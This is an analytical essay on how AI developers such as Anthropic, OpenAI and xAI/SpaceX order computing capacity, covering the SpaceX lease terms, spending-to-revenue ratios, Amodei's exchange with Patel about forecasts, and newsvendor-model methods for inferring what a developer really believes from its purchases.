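Early reports mostly gave the largest figure for Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) multiplied the monthly price by the three-year term, though it also reported the exit clause. Musk then wrote that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel afterwards, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. On those terms Anthropic had promised at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

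SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own AI models and its customers (WIRED's report, reposted as askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*). Musk said publicly that the lease was short because SpaceX might need the compute back. Both could be true, since SpaceX might have enough machines this year and too few next year.

SpaceX had another reason to stress the short notice period. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and in late May the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX hadn't filed the Anthropic contracts themselves. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied on 1 June that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that it could easily rent the machines to someone else. By the third quarter, Customer B accounted for more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and the October terms didn't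 allow either side to give notice until 2027.

Google also rents SpaceX's machines, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). If all three customers pay at the full rate, SpaceX will receive about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year, which is about as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue.

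The price shows how badly Anthropic needed the capacity. Anthropic said Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts. At the same power per chip, the 325,000 chips in the June terms would draw about 440 megawatts, so $15 billion a year would be about $34 billion a year per gigawatt. Newer chips use more power each, so the true price per gigawatt is probably somewhat lower, but it is still two to three times the rough cost of $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei gave Patel three months earlier.

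SpaceX seems to expect similar prices to last. It forecast revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from renting out AI compute once it has 10 gigawatts running, according to IT之家. If that is an annual figure, which isn't clear, it comes to $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic could pay such a price in 2026 because it was short of compute and had customers waiting. Its own multi-year contracts are cheaper, and it expects them to provide much more capacity by 2028.

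### Who ordered high, who ordered low, and what changed

The table compares the two independent developers' planned or signed compute spending with their revenue at the time. It leaves out SpaceX because revenue from its rockets and satellites could pay for its data centres.

| Developer and date | Average compute spending per year | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2025 | $175 billion ($1.4 trillion over eight years) | $20 billion | 8.8 |
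| Anthropic, December 2025 | $45 billion ($180 billion over four years) | $9 billion | 5.0 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $150 billion ($750 billion over five years) | $50 billion | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $106 billion ($451.6 billion over four and a quarter years) | $68 billion | 1.6 |

OpenAI planned more compute relative to its revenue than Anthropic at both dates. The figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's include spending it hasn't contracted for and Anthropic's latest figure includes only what it has signed. Adding all of Anthropic's estimated TPU spending would raise its ratio to 2.1, still below OpenAI's. Both ratios fell because revenue grew much faster than the plans. By this measure, each company was taking a smaller risk in late 2026 than a year before.

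**Anthropic** ordered low and then changed its plans quickly, mainly in the spring of 2026. The clearest cause was news about demand. Amodei aims to buy only what Anthropic could pay for at the 10 percent quantile, and a tripling of revenue in one quarter must have raised that quantile a lot. Raising money also became cheaper. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and in its last filing before the sale it offered 801 million of its own shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)), which would raise $56 billion to $62 billion. By 4 December the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price, Forlini reports. But Anthropic had signed most of its contracts before the listing, so the money from the sale can't explain them unless Anthropic was counting on it.

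**OpenAI** ordered a lot of computing power in 2025, when it was beating its revenue targets and investors and suppliers were eager to help. Its spending forecast was still rising in September 2026. Since then, sales have stalled and money has become harder to raise. OpenAI hasn't publicly lowered its compute plans, and it may not be able to lower them quickly, because it signed its largest contracts in 2025.

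**xAI** ordered the most computing power relative to its own customers' demand, and ordered it earliest. Its forecast for Grok seems to have been inaccurate, but the cost of its surplus fell sharply when its rivals ran short, and SpaceX kept building. According to IT之家, Musk was aiming for more than a million chips at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. The surplus will stay cheap only while the shortage lasts. Anthropic and Google can both leave in 2027, so SpaceX may find out within months how much its machines are worth to customers with other options.

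## What purchases reveal about a developer's real forecast

Anthropic has signed very large contracts for compute, but the AI predictions of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seem to call for much larger ones. Patel raised this with him in February 2026. Anthropic had predicted that AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually by late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel argued that anyone who expected this would want the biggest data centre they could get, since employers pay about $50 trillion a year in wages. He thought Amodei should have wanted $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest.

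Patel treated a developer's purchases as a better guide to its beliefs than its statements. He told Amodei that Anthropic's purchases of computing power would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said that wasn't his view and gave four reasons for buying less.

### Amodei's replies

Revenue lags capability because customers take time to adopt new tools. Large companies have to clear new software with their lawyers and security staff, so they adopt Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, months later than start-ups do. Medicine is slower still. Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

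Revenue hasn't lagged so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. In reality, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, even though events overall had moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. But most of that money came from quick adopters, and Amodei's argument is about slow adopters.

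Many AI researchers expect a much longer lag than Amodei does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69-year gap between the two dates.

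Patel answered that the geniuses needn't wait for customers, because they could start their own companies or work on AI research inside the lab. Amodei replied that the returns to research diminish quickly. He said less about the companies, only that drug trials and similar obstacles would still take time.

The lag also matters less than it seems, because a developer doesn't have to order compute for 2029 in 2026. Anthropic buys most new capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In February 2026 it had to decide mainly about 2027, so a cautious order for 2027 is compatible with expecting trillions in 2030.

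Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic shows that a one-year error would be fatal for a company buying $1 trillion of compute a year, the figure he used as his example. He then asked Patel whether $1 trillion a year would bring much more benefit than $300 billion, and his argument is weaker at the smaller figure. If Anthropic had ordered $300 billion a year from the end of 2027 and its tenfold growth came a year late, its revenue would be running at $100 billion a year when the bills began and would pass $300 billion in less than six months. If it spent all its revenue on compute, it would fall about $56 billion short before revenue caught up, which is less than half the cash it held by the autumn of 2026. If growth were fivefold and also a year late, it would be about $176 billion short in 2028 and probably wouldn't survive. So $300 billion a year would have been a dangerous order, but one mistake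 of the kind Amodei described wouldn't have been enough to ruin the company.

Amodei said that $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced", and his own figures support him. Spread over five years, that is $2 trillion a year, which would pay for 133 to 200 gigawatts at his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt. He expected the whole industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027. But an order of $300 billion a year would need only 20 to 30 gigawatts, about half of what he expected the industry to build in those two years, which would be hard to get but not impossible. Scarcity is also an odd reason to hold back, since it normally makes buyers order earlier and ask for more.

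The industry's build-out does match the forecast. "You're getting exactly what you predict," Amodei told Patel. He expected construction to keep tripling, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, and concluded that the industry would be spending several trillion dollars a year on compute by then.

Amodei's figure for 2026 is plausible. The largest technology companies expected to spend about $745 billion that year, which would pay for up to 15 gigawatts at more than $50 billion each. His later figures are much harder to believe. At the same cost, building 300 gigawatts in 2029 alone would cost about $15 trillion, while the five largest cloud companies had committed a little over $3 trillion by October 2026, some of it for the next 30 years. In Grid Strategies' benchmark, which is based on chip shipments, American data centres grow by 60 to 65 gigawatts by 2030. Even if the rest of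 the world built twice as much, the total would be under 200 gigawatts, compared with about 450 on Amodei's path. Forecasts of data-centre demand have kept rising, so the benchmark may be too low. Still, the computing power that Amodei matched with his prediction was an extrapolation, and nobody had ordered it.

The industry's total also doesn't show that Anthropic's share is large enough. Amodei expects three or four companies to lead the market. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* says Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30. Ten gigawatts is about 7 percent of what Amodei expected the industry to build by the end of 2028.

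Amodei's replies explain why Anthropic didn't order trillions of dollars of compute, which hardly anyone would have advised, but not why it ordered as little as it did. Patel could still be right that Amodei's private forecast was lower than his public one.

### One order, several beliefs

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the research organisation RAND, count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". But a bet depends on what the bettor can afford to lose as well as on what they expect. In the running example, a developer that places an order of 111 units could have any of these forecasts:

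| Median forecast | Revenue per used unit | Cash | Ruin cost | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | $3 | any | none | 111 |
| 100 | $2.23 | any | none | 111 |
| 100 | $3 | $50 | $300 | 111 |
| 179 | $3 | none | about $1,800 | 111 |

The developer in the last row expects more than twice as much demand as the one in the first. An outsider who saw only the order couldn't tell which of them had placed it, and would be wrong to call either one insincere.

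A developer's response to changed circumstances is more informative. Suppose each developer's cash rises to $150. The developer with a median forecast of 79 and no ruin cost still orders 111, because cash never affected its decision. The developer with a median forecast of 100 and a ruin cost of $300 can now pay its whole bill whatever happens, so it orders 141.

### Working backwards from many decisions

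Researchers can estimate the costs that shaped a decision-maker's choices if they have enough past decisions and know what the decision-maker believed. Cohen and colleagues did this for a supplier of chip-making equipment, which had to choose when to start work on a customer's provisional orders. Of the 143 provisional orders in their data, the customer cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of 76.

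They treated this as a newsvendor problem in which the supplier chooses a time instead of a quantity. Let p be the probability that the customer cancels, and let c, h and g be the supplier's monthly costs of working on an order that the customer later cancels, of finishing early and of finishing late. Let G be the probability that the customer has already made a final decision, and F the probability that it is already too late to finish on time. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile until

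p·c·(1 − G) + (1 − p)·h·(1 − F) = (1 − p)·g·F.

The left side is what the supplier expects to save by waiting, and the right side is what it expects to lose. Cohen and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the records, assumed that the supplier knew them, and looked for the costs that best explained when it finished each machine. They estimated that cancellation costs the supplier about twice as much as lateness, and early completion about three times as much as lateness. A supplier with those costs should start so late that it misses the delivery date three times out of four, even when the order is certain to go ahead.

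The method relies heavily on the assumption that the supplier knew the true probabilities. A supplier that expected the customer to cancel 60 percent of its orders, when the true figure was 30 percent, would also start late, and an analyst using the method would mistake its pessimism for a high cost.

In *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008) studied how one hospital reserved operating room time for 258 heart operations. The hospital had to reserve the time before anyone knew how long each surgery would take. If it reserved too much, the room and staff sat idle, and if it reserved too little, the staff worked late. Olivares and colleagues estimated the range of likely durations for each operation from the procedure, the patient and the surgeon, then checked where in that range the reserved time fell.

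The hospital reserved too little time in more than half of the cases. If its forecasts were right on average, it acted as though an idle minute cost about 1.6 times as much as a minute of overrun. This was surprising, because earlier studies had found that overtime costs hospitals more than idle time. But evidence from other hospitals suggested that surgical teams underestimate how long operations take. When Olivares and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were 20 percent too low, the same reservations implied that an idle minute cost only half as much as a minute of overrun. They conclude that it's impossible to tell from reservations alone whether a hospital's forecasts are low or its idle time is expensive.

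Surgeons may understate the length of a routine operation to fit it into a crowded schedule, but they have less need to do so when the patient is urgent. Emergencies overran 54 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for other operations. When Olivares and colleagues fixed the costs at a published estimate, they found that forecasts were about 15 percent too low on average, with almost no bias for emergencies. This evidence of understatement isn't conclusive, because emergencies often use staff and rooms set aside for them, so idle time may cost less.

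### What it would take to do this for AI

An outsider would need three kinds of record to use these methods on an AI developer. The first is a list of its orders, with dates, prices, delivery times and exit terms. The second is the range of demand it expected when it signed each one, which its planning team and perhaps its lenders will have seen. The third is the demand that followed, including customers it turned away. Olivares and colleagues had an advantage because a hospital records how long every operation takes, whereas a developer that runs out of compute sees only part of its demand.

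Even with these records, there might be too few orders for a study. Anthropic has signed perhaps a dozen very large contracts, and its costs changed from one to the next. Cloud companies could more easily run such a study, because many customers reserve capacity from them and then use varying amounts of it. Their data would show how ordinary customers weigh having idle chips against having too few, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI does.

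A cruder method is available now because Amodei has said how he decides how much computing power to order. He wants an order that Anthropic could pay for even if demand is only at the 10th percentile of its forecast. Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If it follows this rule and plans to pay from revenue, it must think it has about a 90 percent chance of earning at least that much a year. The median forecast this implies depends on how uncertain Anthropic is about its revenue.

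| Log standard deviation | Implied median revenue per year |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about $195 billion |
| 0.8 | about $325 billion |
| 1.2 | about $545 billion |

All three fit Amodei's remark to Patel that the company was planning to support "hundreds of billions, not trillions". They also fit the slowest path he found plausible, in which industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and reaches trillions by 2030. So his purchases are consistent with his public statements, but mostly with the more cautious ones.

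These medians are rough. Anthropic also has to pay salaries, so it needs more revenue than its compute bill, but it can draw on its cash and leave some of its contracts early. It will probably sign more contracts for 2029 and 2030, and each one would raise the implied median. Amodei may also follow his rule only loosely.

### How leaders' predictions have turned out

If leaders exaggerate to sell their companies, their predictions should come true late or not at all. In October 2026, Todd, a writer who had forecast rapid progress, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the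 median answer was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

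This suggests that leaders' statements about what AI can do were more accurate than most people's, though a little early. If Amodei's forecast of one to three years for the "country of geniuses" were stretched in the same way, it would become one to nine years. A developer that expected this would be right not to order trillions of dollars of compute. But Todd's rule comes from short predictions, and nobody knows whether the error grows in proportion over longer ones.

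Leaders may lean slightly towards early dates for reasons other than salesmanship. Todd notes that the *AI 2027* scenario described its writers' most likely path, which came earlier than their median. A leader who names the most likely date will also tend to be early, because projects can slip by years but can't finish before they start. Leaders also see unreleased models, which may have made their forecasts more accurate than other people's.

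Todd's scoring is limited evidence about honesty. He checked his own forecasts against numbers, but summed up the leaders with a rule of thumb. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months, which made high forecasts look better. On benchmarks he was too cautious himself, predicting that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. He also predicted that frontier AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but thought this might be his one overoptimistic forecast. Orders for compute depend mostly on revenue, so good predictions about benchmarks are weak evidence about orders.

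The verdict also depends on who counts as a leader and how strictly the scorer applies deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including one each from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by late 2025. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, but conceded that it was true only "at some places". Whether the prediction missed therefore depends on whose code the scorer counts.

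Some leaders' predictions were far bolder than Todd's summary suggests. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, quotes Musk as saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive in 2025 and would come in 2026 "for sure". It also quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd credits him as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Industry figures would therefore probably look much more reliable to someone who scored only Schmidt than to someone who scored only Musk.

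### Telling the explanations apart

At least five things could explain the gap between what developers predict and what they buy. More than one may apply to the same company, but each should produce different evidence.

A developer that fears bankruptcy should order more computing power when it has more cash, even if it has learned nothing new about demand. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is a test of this. If its orders jump in 2027 while its growth continues as expected, fear of bankruptcy was probably holding them down. The test is imperfect, because investors are most generous when demand looks strong, and because Anthropic may have counted on the money when it signed its earlier contracts.

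A developer that expects customers to arrive late should raise its orders when customers spend more, not when its models improve. Anthropic's plans grew quickly after its revenue tripled in early 2026, which fits this explanation but also fits fear of ruin, since higher revenue makes a larger bill safer. An offer of capacity that the developer could return at any time without charge would distinguish the two explanations. A developer that feared ruin would accept the offer, while one that was sure its customers were years away would have little use for the capacity outside research.

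If developers buy less computing power than they want because suppliers can't sell them more, they should accept nearly every offer, pay high prices and sign as soon as new capacity appears. Anthropic did all of this with SpaceX in May 2026. But a shortage of machines that are ready today doesn't show that Anthropic had been unable to order machines for 2028. In December 2025 it reportedly planned to spend $180 billion on servers through 2029, and within a year it had signed for $451.6 billion through 2030, so suppliers were evidently able to promise much more than it had asked for. A list of the long-term offers Anthropic declined in 2025 would show whether scarce supply had limited its orders.

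A developer that inflates its forecasts as salesmanship can be expected to announce capacity that it never orders. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the fraction of forecast orders that the chip maker they studied never bought, and an outsider could calculate the same fraction for announced gigawatts. Inflated announcements should be most common before a company raises money and when chips are scarce. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan with Nvidia, which ended as a share purchase, would count as unordered capacity. A sincere plan that fell through would also count, so the fraction is an upper limit on exaggeration.

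**Risk passed to others.** A developer may believe its own forecast and still commit to buying little because it has persuaded someone else to build the capacity. Cohen and colleagues found that the chip maker bore no direct cost for forecasting too much, because the supplier took on the entire risk of building a machine nobody wanted. If this explanation is right, rather than salesmanship, someone will build the capacity. One can check this by comparing the value of what partners have built or financed for a developer with what the developer has to pay them. OpenAI's four largest known contracts came to about $610 billion when Altman was citing $1.4 trillion. If partners go on to build most of the difference, they will bear the risk, and the construction will reflect their confidence in OpenAI as well as OpenAI's own. If they don't, at least some of the $1.4 trillion was salesmanship, or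 a plan that shrank.
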